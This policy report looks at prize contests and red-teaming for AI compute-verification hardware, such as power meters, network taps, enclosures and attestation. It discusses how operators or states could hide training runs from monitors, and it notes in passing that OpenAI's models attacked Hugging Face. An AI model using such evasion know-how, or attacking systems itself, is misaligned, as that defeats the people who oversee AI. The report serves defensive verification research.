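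3. Each team submits a design for a verification system. Judges and outside experts look for weaknesses on paper and choose the best.
4. Companies donate hardware for a series of small clusters, possibly with help from philanthropy.
5. Each team gets full control of a cluster, for example one drawing less than 1 megawatt, and runs real AI work on it.
6. The teams enter into a series of mock agreements about how they will use their clusters.
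7. Teams win prizes for breaking an agreement without other participants catching them, or for proving that another team broke one.

One megawatt supports roughly 1,000 H100 chips, enough for serious training across many machines. Each team could spend its budget on verification devices and install them freely on its own cluster, or on another team's if both teams agreed.

This would test installation and physical security, which a contest on recorded data can't. It would also make every team think like both a verifier and a cheat. A team that has hidden training from a rival's power meter will probably have good ideas for improving its own.

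The outline leaves some problems to solve. The organisers need another way to know when a team has cheated and nobody has noticed. They could require each team to give them a sealed plan before cheating, then check the team's records and the model it trained. They also need a penalty for false accusations, which IFP doesn't mention. Without one, a team could accuse every rival in every round and be rewarded whenever it happened to be right.

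The consent rule could also weaken the contest, because a team that intends to cheat will refuse any device that might expose it. States would do the same, but they would settle which devices to accept when they negotiated the agreement, and the mock agreements should also specify this. Because the judges would choose teams based on their verification designs, a group that is excellent at breaking systems but has never built one might not get in. IFP would let teams share their clusters with other groups, which would partly address this problem.

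The grand challenge would produce too few trials to estimate a miss rate. If six teams each had five chances to cheat and their rivals caught them every time, the 30 results would show only that the miss rate was below about 10%. The challenge would be better at finding weaknesses, and organisers could then test the repairs many times in cheaper contests.

### Lucid's testbed

Lucid Computing's testbed also has attackers work on real hardware, though it is not a prize competition. Lucid is equipping two servers, with 16 H100 chips in total, to support claims about where the chips are, what they are being used for and which model they have loaded. To check how the chips are used, a node inside the cluster compares telemetry with a signed list of declared jobs. The host institute's red team will try to fake power readings and attestations, hide network traffic and tamper with the hardware.

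Lucid and the institute agree on a publication protocol before testing starts and publish the results whether or not the system withstands the tests. Prize organisers should copy this, because companies that lose a contest have little reason to publicise how someone broke their device.

Lucid's targets are to estimate computing from power use to within 10% on H100 benchmarks, detect any unauthorised movement of the chips, detect network traffic above an agreed limit, and fix every serious flaw the red team finds. It aims to get the main components through red-teaming within 18 months. None of the targets measures how often disguised training would go undetected. The 10% target may also be easy to meet on benchmarks but hard to meet when an operator is cheating. The A100 measurements suggest that an operator who chooses operations to save energy could hide far more than 10%.

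A paid red team and an open contest may find different flaws. The institute can give its own testers months of access to a working cluster, which would be hard to offer to strangers. An open contest can attract people whom neither Lucid nor the institute would have thought to hire.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge has a more detailed public record than any other earlier contest in computer security. Between 2023 and 2025, teams built AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs so that they had a list of known flaws to check the results against.

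*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the finalists' code and the official results. The semifinal reduced 42 entrants to seven. The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for commercial language models. IFP's grand challenge would support its teams similarly.

The finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million of the contest's $29.5 million in prizes. DARPA required finalists to release their systems as open source and offered another $1.4 million for putting the technology into use.

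In the semifinal a year earlier, competitors found 22 of the planted flaws (37%) and repaired 15 (25%) (DARPA, 2024). Language models improved a great deal during that year, so the contest can't be the only reason the results got better.

The organisers also corrected mistakes in their own design. In the semifinal, a system could get credit for a repair only if it had first demonstrated the flaw, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repairs but poor at finding flaws. In the final, the organisers tested each repair against the demonstrations from all the teams. A detector contest could likewise run every detector against every attacker's disguises. The final also began with three unscored rounds, in which teams and organisers could find faults in their software before any money was at stake.

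DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes extensive measures to prevent tricks. Systems lost points for wrong or duplicate answers, and an answer at the deadline was worth half as much as an immediate one. The rules banned repairs that merely hid a flaw. They also banned teams from looking for signs of the organisers' programming style, since that would help find planted flaws but not real ones. A workload classifier could gain a similar unfair advantage by learning to recognise the organiser's test software.

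The penalty for mistakes was mild. Zhang and colleagues report that a system that was right only half the time lost about 6% of its points. A penalty this small makes sense for software, where a maintainer can ignore a bad report, but it would be much too lenient for accusations that a state had broken an agreement. The planted flaws also stayed the same throughout the final, and nobody studied a team's system to design flaws it would miss, as attackers in a detector contest would.

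### Contests with human attackers

The attackers in DARPA's 2020 hardware bug bounty could adapt. The agency had paid research teams to design processors that block common kinds of software attack. From July to October, more than 580 security researchers recruited through the company Synack spent over 13,000 hours trying to break the designs. They found ten valid weaknesses, seven of which DARPA classed as critical.

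That is one weakness for every 1,300 hours of work. An organiser of an enclosure or attestation contest could report a similar figure, which would give some indication of the effort needed even without a set of trials from which to calculate a miss rate. But the researchers attacked the processors remotely, through simulated versions in the cloud, so their figure doesn't indicate how much effort an attacker would need with the chip on a workbench, as a cheating state would have it.

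The British and American governments included attackers in their privacy-technology prizes of 2022 and 2023, worth a combined $1.6 million. Teams had to train AI models on data held by several organisations without exposing anyone's records. One task was to detect financial crime and the other to predict infections in a pandemic, both using artificial data. After the builders submitted their systems, separate red teams competed for their own prizes by attacking the leading ones, and the results counted towards the final judging. This is similar to the last round of the detector contest described above, although the builders and attackers met only once, so they could not adapt to each other over several rounds.

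Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, ran a much simpler contest for its RP2350 chip. In August 2024, it offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from the chip's protected memory. When nobody had claimed the money after about a month, the company doubled the prize and allowed more time. By the end of the year, four entrants had succeeded in different ways, and the company paid each $20,000. It published the results and fixed several weaknesses in a revised chip the next year.

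The RP2350 chip costs about a dollar, so entrants could ruin as many as they liked while practising, but attackers of AI servers could not afford to ruin servers so freely.

In July 2025, Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000 for defeating the chip's encryption code. Nobody had succeeded by the autumn, so the company switched off one of the code's protections and invited people to try again. A verification contest could do the same with an enclosure or detector that nobody has beaten. Removing one defence at a time would show which one is stopping the attackers, and how much protection would remain if a state got around it.

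## Running a prize and putting its results to use

Raspberry Pi wrote its own contest rules, sold the chips, paid the winners and fixed the faults they found. In an AI verification prize, different organisations would do these jobs. A donor would provide the money, CAISI might run the contest, and the hardware would probably belong to someone else. Governments and data-centre operators would use the results, but may have had no part in the contest.

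### What US law allows

US agencies get their general power to run prizes from section 3719 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 2011 and widened in 2017. It lets the head of an agency offer a prize for any innovation that could advance the agency's mission. CAISI is part of NIST, which belongs to the Department of Commerce, so CAISI would presumably need the department to delegate that power. NIST has some experience with prizes, having sponsored two of the 44 federal competitions on health and biology data that CSET studied, with about $1.1 million on offer.

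Suppose a foundation wants to give $1 million for a detector contest like the one described above. Under the statute, the work would go roughly like this:

1. CAISI consults people inside and outside government about the topic.
2. The foundation commits the whole sum in writing. CAISI can't announce the contest before that.
3. CAISI publishes the subject, the rules on who may enter, the prize and the basis for choosing a winner.
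4. CAISI, or an organisation running the contest for it, appoints the judges.
5. The White House science office later reports to Congress on the contest, including how much private money went into it and where the money came from.

Awarding more than $1 million would require the agency head's approval, and offering more than $50 million would require 30 days' notice to Congress.

An agency can hire a nonprofit or, since 2017, a company to run the contest. IFP quotes the older wording of the law, which allowed only nonprofits. Private money can also pay for designing and running the contest, which matters here because attacking an enclosure properly could cost more than the prize. However, an agency can spend donated money only as far as Congress's spending acts allow. The simplest arrangement is probably for a nonprofit to hold the money and pay the winners while CAISI sets the test and appoints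 the judges.

A foundation could run the prize without the government. IFP favors government involvement because it may be needed to get the leading AI companies to cooperate closely, and because officials know what would have to be checked under a future agreement. But the prize would then depend on CAISI, a small office. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, though that would have to cover all of the office's work. Gallo (2020), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, suggested that Congress examine whether agencies can design and run prizes well, and noted that there was little information on what federal prizes had achieved.

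### When donors have a stake in the result

Much of the philanthropic money for such a prize could come from AI companies or people who became rich working for them. A company might prefer a verification tool that is cheap and reveals little. An employee with shares in the company might lose money if an agreement slowed the company down, or gain if the agreement mainly held back its rivals.

The statute forbids an agency to give donors special consideration in return for their donations. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in an entrant from judging, but it has no similar rule for people who work for a donor. An employee of an AI company that paid for the prize could legally sit on the panel if neither the company nor anyone else with ties to the employee had entered. Outside judges are optional under the statute, whereas NASA's separate prize law requires them. CAISI could adopt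 the stricter rule and also exclude donors' staff. Judging panels are exempt from the law that normally requires federal advisory committees to meet in public, so CAISI should also publish the judges' interests and the reasons for their decisions.

Even honest, independent judges can't do much about a donor who serves its own interests by choosing the prize question. For example, a chipmaker could fund a prize for attestation, which relies on its own chips, but give nothing for power meters that work without its help. It would be safer for CAISI to choose the problems first and ask donors to pay into a common fund for all of them.

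Donated computing raises the same issue. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the evaluation organisation METR conducted an outside inquiry. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. The investigators therefore depended on the company they were investigating for an expensive resource, though this isn't evidence that METR was lenient. A company that lends equipment to a prize should commit it for the whole contest, with no right to withdraw it or to approve the results before publication.

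Yang (2026) reports in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* that SFC, a philanthropic organisation, is offering $5 million to $20 million to non-government bodies that get frontier AI companies to help inspect one another's security before models are released. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is putting up at least $5 million. An independent auditor starts each inspection and is responsible for it, while the rival company works for the auditor as a contractor, supplying experts and computing. This division of roles is useful because the people with the most relevant skills all work for interested parties, and it uses their skills without putting them in charge.

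### Who may win

To win cash under section 3719, an individual must be a US citizen or permanent resident, and a private organisation must be incorporated and mainly based in the United States. IFP lists CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute as possible teams in its grand challenge. CAISI can't win cash because it is a federal body, and the statute is unclear on whether a foreign government body could. These limits apply only to the cash, so CAISI could let foreign teams enter and could test and rank their work.

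Limits like these suit a contest whose purpose is national advantage. In September 2026, the Energy Department announced such a contest, with up to $215 million for reaching milestones towards a fault-tolerant quantum computer. Graham (2026), in *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*, reports that only domestic firms are eligible. A Senate bill summarised by Congress Docket would create a series of AI prizes at the National Science Foundation (NSF), on topics including safety and national security, and would keep the rule on US incorporation. But a verification device is useless if only one side trusts it, and an all-American list of winners would make a Chinese engineer more suspicious of it.

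IFP accepts some loss of foreign confidence for the sake of speed. It hopes diplomats can begin to address the problem, and recommends using the US–China dialogue on AI to discuss which verification technologies the two countries would use and whether they would audit each other directly or use a third party. Those talks should start before CAISI writes the rules. Otherwise a team might spend a year building a device that meets the specification but that China would never have accepted, for instance because it contains an American processor.

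Chinese and Western researchers have begun to discuss together how to make research on verification mechanisms "mutually trusted", as in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026). The paper divides verification into approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and says that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

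A winner's nationality probably matters most for infrastructure. If an American team won a contest for faster cryptographic proofs, Chinese engineers could write their own program to check the proofs. They couldn't do that with a sealed box, so its design would have to let them inspect the parts or make the box safe to use even if they distrusted some parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) attempts the second approach, with a gateway that uses network taps to capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. A contest could reject any entry whose security depends on trusting one country's processor.

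Another option is for the United States and China to hold separate contests. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that binding agreements between the two countries are probably out of reach for now, and that each should make progress on AI safety in parallel. The two governments could publish the same test and each pay its own winners. They could then exchange the finalists' designs, and each side's attackers could try to break the other side's designs. Neither government would have to pay foreigners or let them into a laboratory. Entrants would still need to obey export-control law, which might require a licence to send a device or an unpublished design abroad.

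A private foundation has more freedom to fund foreign teams. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, opened its 2025 *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* to grant applicants from every country. A similar funder could pay foreign teams that did well in CAISI's contest but could not collect its prize money.

### Sharing the hardware

A contest on recorded power readings needs no special equipment, but other contests require an AI server or a rack costing over $3 million. Sixteen teams would spend $48 million if each bought a rack. Sharing one rack in two-week turns would take them about seven months and cost less than $190,000 per team for hardware, plus staff and electricity.

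IFP proposes that AIVEC coordinate testbeds of this kind, partly with donated equipment. Researchers in companies, government and nonprofits would be allowed to tamper with the verification components and even break them. The same clusters might later be used for the grand challenge.

Sharing a rack of chips is difficult when teams are trying to break into the hardware. One team could drill in the wrong place and stop the contest for everybody, and a skilled attacker might leave something in the firmware to spy on the next team. An organiser could reserve the rack for tests that need many chips, give attackers separate servers and let them practise on broken ones. It would also have to restore the firmware from a trusted copy between teams.

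By law, entrants in a federal contest must have liability insurance or show that they could pay for damage, including damage to government property, in amounts the agency sets. A group of students could hardly insure a $3 million rack, and an attacker whose task is to cut into a server shouldn't have to insure against that damage. Agencies can waive this requirement, and CAISI should do so for damage that the contest's rules permit. Entrants may use federal facilities as long as all of them get access on equitable terms.

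AI companies can afford to donate. In October 2026, a group including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). A thousandth of that sum would buy six servers at $400,000 each. But computing credits don't suit much of this work. A team can use them to develop a recomputation program or generate training runs, but the cloud company won't let it attach a probe to a server's power cable. For work on meters, taps and enclosures, the organiser needs machines that teams can physically handle, preferably of the same generation as those in current data centres.

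### When entries cost almost nothing

Anyone can now ask an AI system for a plausible entry to a technical contest. Bug bounties met this problem early.

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, started a bounty in 2019. It paid over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed flaws, according to The Stack, or somewhat more than $1,000 each. This was good value until invalid AI-written reports began to take up the maintainers' time. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that payments would stop on 31 January. In April, HackerOne stopped taking submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty for a similar reason, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). In October, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products through its bounty. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source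 bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) describes reviewers overwhelmed by invalid AI-generated reports. Google had warned of the surge in March, while also praising AI as a tool for finding bugs, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*.

What happened later at curl is more worrying for a prize organiser. Reports kept coming after the payments stopped, and their quality improved. Stenberg calls the situation since about March 2026 "high quality chaos". A filter can remove nonsense, but someone still has to read all the good reports, even if there are a hundred of them.

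Reading research carefully is expensive. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a funder of basic science, committed $15 million in money and resources for mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research. OpenAI's repository listed 719 manuscripts. Spending the full $15 million on those manuscripts would come to about $21,000 each.

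A prize for AI verification research would have few judges to choose from. Sixteen teams of three would have 48 members, about as many people as IFP thinks work in the whole field, and nobody with a financial interest in any team could judge. Organisers would have to recruit judges from neighbouring subjects. They could start with the hundred or more people at the May workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026*, since its programme included confidential computing, cryptographic proofs and sensors.

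Automatic checks can reduce the time experts spend judging entries. If a contest gets 2,000 entries and an expert needs 20 hours to examine each one properly, examining them all would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of one person's working life. If a program first ran every entry on hidden data and passed on the best 40, the experts would need 800 hours. Entrants who attack a verification system should have to submit an attack that works, such as a forged attestation that the standard software accepts, so that a program can check it. Entrants will also try to game the program, so the experts should spend much of their 800 hours looking for tricks.

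A limit of three entries per team makes people choose their best work. It also keeps hidden tests useful for longer, because entrants learn something about the hidden data from each score. But the limit doesn't stop a large number of people from sending one entry each, or one person from registering under many names. Federal contests have an advantage in preventing duplicate registrations because they already have to establish who is eligible for the cash.

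**Deposits** discourage careless entries even when people use false names. Suppose an AI-written entry costs $10 to produce and has one chance in 1,000 of winning $100,000. It is worth $100 on average, so a person could profitably submit as many as the rules allowed. Now suppose each entrant pays $200 and gets it back if the entry passes a basic automatic test. If a careless entry passes 5% of the time, it loses $190 of deposit on average and is no longer worth submitting. A serious team that passes 95% of the time expects to lose $10. The organiser should waive the deposit for people who can't afford it, and the test must be objective, or entrants will dispute refunds.

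A deposit doesn't help with a flood of good submissions like the one curl has now, because people who submit good work get their money back. The organiser would have to make the test harder. That may be welcome in a detector contest, where the field needs harder tests, but it would be a serious problem in a contest for written proposals.

### After the award

The US government can't acquire any rights in an entrant's invention without the entrant's written consent, though it may negotiate a licence. CAISI would need to settle ownership in the contest rules, because a team that has already won has little reason to give up rights or grant a licence.

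Above all, a prize should rule out secrecy, because foreign engineers will want to study the whole design. Ownership is less of a problem, since a patent is a public document and a winner can publish every detail and still charge data-centre owners for the device. Allowing patents would avoid the mistake of the Royal Society of Arts, which drove good inventors away by refusing to reward patented work. Longview Philanthropy strongly preferred projects that would publish their results as open source, but was also willing to give grants to companies that planned to sell the technology.

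Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, suggests another arrangement for a research consortium, in which companies keep the commercial rights and the government may use the results for its own purposes. That would be fine for protecting American data centres, but it gives the other government in a treaty no rights, so the rules would need to let foreign inspectors examine and test the design too.

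Even a published and well-tested prototype is far from ready for use in a working data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how soon they could be used. Most of those feasible now help with monitoring or administrative enforcement. The mechanisms most needed for treaty verification, such as on-chip meters and proofs of how a model was trained, are still in research and development. Koopmanschap and Barten note that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may also stop a scheme before technical limits do. For example, an operator might refuse an enclosure because it voids the warranty on a $400,000 server, even if the enclosure did well against a red team.

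The organiser can find this out early by holding back some of the money. For example, the winner of a $2 million prize might receive $1.2 million after the final and the other $800,000 once the device had run for six months in a data centre that the winner doesn't control. The organiser would need to sign up an operator before announcing the prize. Otherwise the winner could lose $800,000 because no operator would host the device.

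Even modest follow-up can be worthwhile. CSET describes a 2020 federal challenge to find new non-addictive painkillers, after which members of both winning teams signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health to continue sharing their work. One participant's group had never thought of applying its methods to opioids before the contest and went on to set up a research programme. A field of about 50 people would gain a lot from a few such newcomers, provided that somebody pays them after the contest.

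### What grants and public programmes supply

A prize is a poor way to pay for that kind of continuing work. Kraprayoon recommends matching the type of funding to a technology's maturity. Basic research would get small, fast grants. Where engineers can define clear milestones, the government could promise to buy the result or support a focused research organisation, a temporary institute that hires a full-time team to build one thing. Riskier projects would go to DARPA and its counterpart for the intelligence agencies.

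Longview Philanthropy's call covered several of these needs. Longview expected to award $2 million to $10 million for prototypes, enclosures that fit existing chips, red-teaming and workshops. It also considered putting $2 million to $10 million into a focused research organisation aiming to produce a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure within two to three years. For red-teaming, it was open to paying a dedicated team, running a closed contest for vetted attackers with plenty of time and resources, or holding an open contest. It was also interested in contests between builders and attackers of devices that limit how fast data can leave a machine. Grants can pay for contests, so a funder can combine grants and prizes.

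Applying was also easy. Applicants first sent an outline of at most 300 words and could expect a reply within a month. Longview advised spending less than an hour on the outline. Today a similar call might attract thousands of AI-written outlines.

IFP wants DARPA to build complete prototypes that would let AI companies make checkable claims about their computing, and the NSF to pay for the underlying science. The NSF has allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to X-Labs, its programme for independent research organisations, so IFP thinks Congress would not need to provide new money. But the X-Labs budget covers many fields, so verification would have to compete for a share.

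IFP's pilot data centre would address a gap left by prizes and research grants, which don't ensure that separate devices work together. A power meter, a network tap and an enclosure might each win a contest, but the enclosure could block access to the cable that the tap needs. Companies and nonprofits would agree on a complete design and build it at a reasonable cost, though IFP gives no budget. This would probably take several attempts, and intelligence agencies would try to defeat the design.

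| Source of support | Money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Longview's 2025 call | $2 million to $10 million | Prototypes, enclosures, red-teaming, workshops |
| DARPA programme (proposed) | No figure | Complete prototypes |
| NSF programme (proposed) | Part of $1.5 billion for X-Labs over ten years | Underlying science and expensive shared equipment |
| Pilot data centre (proposed) | No figure | Making the parts work together |
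| Prizes (proposed) | No figure | Solutions to well-defined problems, from people the funder may not know |

IFP cites Project Vela as its precedent for the DARPA programme. The agency, then called ARPA, ran Vela to detect nuclear tests. Work began in 1959, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing over whether anyone could police a test ban, although IFP describes Vela as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The first pair of Vela satellites went up in October 1963, a week after the treaty came into force. Harack and colleagues expect early research on AI verification to help in the same way, by making a future agreement cheaper and less of a security risk.

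The US government funded Vela through contracts and grants, and planned to use the satellites itself. They watched from orbit, so the United States didn't need Soviet permission to operate them, as it would need China's to put a power meter in a Chinese data centre. Vela's seismograph programme is a closer match for AI verification. It paid for about 120 standard stations in some 60 countries, and scientists anywhere could obtain the records. Installing the instruments, maintaining them and training people to read them took years of steady funding. The 1963 treaty still didn't cover underground tests, which the seismographs were meant to detect, because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

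## Security risks of relying on prizes

Awarding a prize to a flawed device could do real harm, because a state might stop training new models in the belief that the device would expose a rival who carried on. If nobody wins the prize, the main loss is time. Public contests to choose encryption methods are the best guide to how often such trust is misplaced, because anyone can attack the entries and researchers keep attacking them for years after the organisers have chosen.

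### What surviving a contest proves

In 2017, NIST published 69 proposals for encryption and digital signatures meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and let anyone try to break them. One proposal, SIKE, let two computers agree on a secret key. It built on a 2011 design by David Jao and Luca De Feo, in which the secret is a hidden route between two mathematical objects called elliptic curves.

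*The Case for SIKE* (Costello, 2021) marked the design's tenth anniversary with ten points in its defence and announced cash prizes for breaking two miniature versions. Two researchers claimed the $5,000 prize for the smaller version after 11 weeks, according to Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021). The $50,000 prize for the larger one went unclaimed for more than a year.

On 22 July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium claimed the prize with a method that also broke the full-size versions of SIKE. According to *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023), NIST had advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its selection only 17 days earlier.

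SIKE's users had to publish where the secret route ends and also where it sends a few known points. Castryck and Decru showed that the information about those points lets an attacker guess the secret one small piece at a time and use a theorem from 1997 to test each guess. A wrong guess almost never passes the test. The first public version of the attack took about 62 minutes on one processor core to break the smallest full-size version of SIKE. A forum user called Doge Protocol passed it on to NIST's mailing list in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022). A later version of the attack broke the smallest in ten minutes and the largest in just over three hours. SIKE's own team now states on NIST's website that the method is insecure and nobody should use it.

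The theorem was already 14 years old when Jao and De Feo proposed their design. Microsoft's puzzles measured only how much computing the known attacks needed, so they gave no evidence about attacks nobody had thought of. Similarly, a red team that spends 72 hours on a tamper-evident enclosure tests it only against methods the team knows or can invent in that time.

Less than six months before SIKE was broken, an ordinary computer broke Rainbow, another scheme that had reached NIST's third round. The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC* quotes the cryptographer Jonathan Katz making this comparison.

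The digital signature scheme HAWK was broken in July 2026. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as an experimental system developed by an international team that included Leiden researchers. In May, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) had listed it among the nine schemes advancing after 18 months of evaluation.

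Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, worked with the model Claude Mythos Preview to find the weakness in HAWK, which two years of expert review had missed. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Earlier research had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack, but not whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. The model found one, which reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but restoring their intended strength would have meant doubling the key size, which would have removed much of the reason to use HAWK.

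A failed attack can be misleading evidence of safety. Several copies of the model worked on HAWK together, and the first to consider the idea that eventually worked rejected it as infeasible. A second copy persisted with it. If the organisers of a contest had used only the first copy, they would have recorded another unsuccessful attack.

**How often winners fail.** *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein 2023) notes that any selection which excludes publicly broken designs looks perfect at first, because the failures come later. By late 2023, Bernstein counted 48% of NIST's 69 original proposals as broken, meaning that the smallest version of each was known to be easier to break than a standard cipher. Of the proposals that nobody had broken in the first round, 25% had failed since. Of those that NIST picked for the second round, 36% had failed. The 36% figure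 is somewhat harsh on NIST, because Bernstein judged every proposal as submitted in 2017 and ignored later repairs. But even 25% is a high failure rate for designs that had survived more than a year of public attack.

Nobody has a comparable figure for AI verification devices. Suppose, for illustration, that a power meter, a network tap and an enclosure have each won a contest, and that each has an independent 25% chance of containing a serious flaw. The chance that at least one is flawed is

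1 − 0.75^3 = 58%

while the chance that all three are flawed is 0.25^3, or 1.6%. If a cheat needs only one flaw, three prize-winning devices give less security than any one of them. If the cheat has to defeat all three, they give far more. Baker and colleagues' six layers of evidence aim for the second situation, but devices in the same building can easily end up in the first. A tap is worth little if someone can open its enclosure unnoticed.

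NIST's open contest exposed the weaknesses in SIKE and HAWK before either was standardised, and in the best case, the schemes that survive such contests will deserve more trust. NIST also asks for attacks. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) encouraged people to break the candidates and said that past attacks had helped NIST choose schemes and correct mistakes in them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, since the world is still choosing its new encryption methods.

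The case for contests is convincing in cryptography but applies only partly to AI verification. Far fewer people can attack a sealed server than a published algorithm, which anyone with a laptop can attack. NIST also had alternatives to fall back on, since eight candidates remained when HAWK's designers withdrew it, according to Encryption Consulting. A treaty that relied on one type of enclosure, already installed in hundreds of data centres, would have no such alternatives.

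A sponsor should therefore hold the contest well before anyone needs the device, keep at least two different designs in development, and continue paying for attacks after the award. AI makes these attacks cheaper. Attacking three winning designs four times a year, each time with a new model, would cost $1.2 million at the price of the HAWK attack. That would cover attacks on the software and mathematics, but people would still have to carry out physical attacks such as drilling.

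### Attackers who keep what they find

A prize competition reveals only the attacks that participants submit. Someone who finds a way to defeat a device could instead sell the method or save it for later.

Public challenges offer much less money than exploit brokers advertise. Raspberry Pi paid $20,000 for each successful attack on its chip, and Microsoft's larger SIKE prize was $50,000. In 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for attacks on phones. In 2024, Crowdfense, a company that buys software flaws and sells them to governments, listed $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into iPhones. Apple raised its top bounty to $2 million in 2025. Brokers may pay less than they advertise, but the difference is still very large.

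The market for flaws in verification devices would be much smaller than the market for flaws in phones. Dozens of intelligence agencies want to read phones, but perhaps only two states would want to fool a particular power meter, and someone who found a flaw would have trouble reaching either one safely. Still, the right buyer might pay a great deal for the flaw, because it would protect a secret training run that might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the finder saw even a 10% chance of selling it for $5 million, the expected income would be $500,000, so money alone would not persuade them to take a $20,000 bounty instead.

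Most researchers have reasons besides money to disclose an attack. They want to publish, and selling the attack to a foreign intelligence service could put them in prison. Castryck and Decru made their attack public within about a week of claiming the $50,000 prize, and publishing it will probably do more for their careers than the money.

States that expect to be inspected are the attackers whose methods matter most, but they are the least likely to enter a prize competition. Prize money means nothing to them, and reporting a flaw would lead to its repair and show a rival what their engineers can do. A state that has found a weakness in one finalist does best to stay silent and hope that design wins.

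If attackers may keep their findings secret, a contest with no reported attack is weaker evidence of security than it appears. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a device has a serious flaw, and that attackers would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If they always report what they find, a contest with no reported attack lowers the estimated chance of a flaw from 50% to 17%. If they report only half the time, it lowers the estimate only to 38%.

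Outsiders are bad at guessing what others are withholding. On 28 November 2026, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, gave a reason to suspect that rumours of AI companies withholding results too dangerous to publish were false. A week later, two AI companies announced that they were withholding such results.

IFP acknowledges that it is "virtually impossible" for a mock contest to produce attacks as strong as those a leading state might attempt against a real agreement. It intends its proposed grand challenge to improve on building devices without anyone trying to defeat them, not to replace thorough testing by intelligence services.

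Larger bounties would help with private finders. Paying a second person who reports the same flaw would also help, since a finder waiting for a better offer would have less reason to fear losing everything to someone faster. Bounties are the wrong tool for state attackers. Instead, the American and Chinese governments could each have their own specialists attack a proposed device in private before agreeing to use it. Each government would be tempted to hide the flaws it could exploit, but each also has to trust the same device in the other's data centres, so it has good reason to insist on a repair if it thinks its rival will find the flaw too.

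### Who should learn of a flaw, and when

Publishing a successful attack lets builders fix the device, but it also shows cheats how to defeat it. This problem became urgent for cryptography on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical and said they posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

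The two companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also added safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They advised everyone else to move to the new standards, and brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Users can follow that advice without knowing the attack, which is a strong argument for withholding it.

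Secrecy, however, limits outside scrutiny. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the companies' statement named no algorithm, and that two official notices of 2 December differed in tone. In one, three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The article objects that knowledge of where the internet's encryption fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. People outside that group cannot check which notice is more accurate.

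The day before the joint statement, Turing Award winner Goldwasser argued that careful disclosure is essential when an attack threatens systems in use, particularly if defenders need time (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But Goldwasser considers slowing the research itself a mistake, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000, which plenty of organisations can afford. The argument is weaker for hardware attacks that require a rack of chips and months of practice, since fewer people could repeat them.

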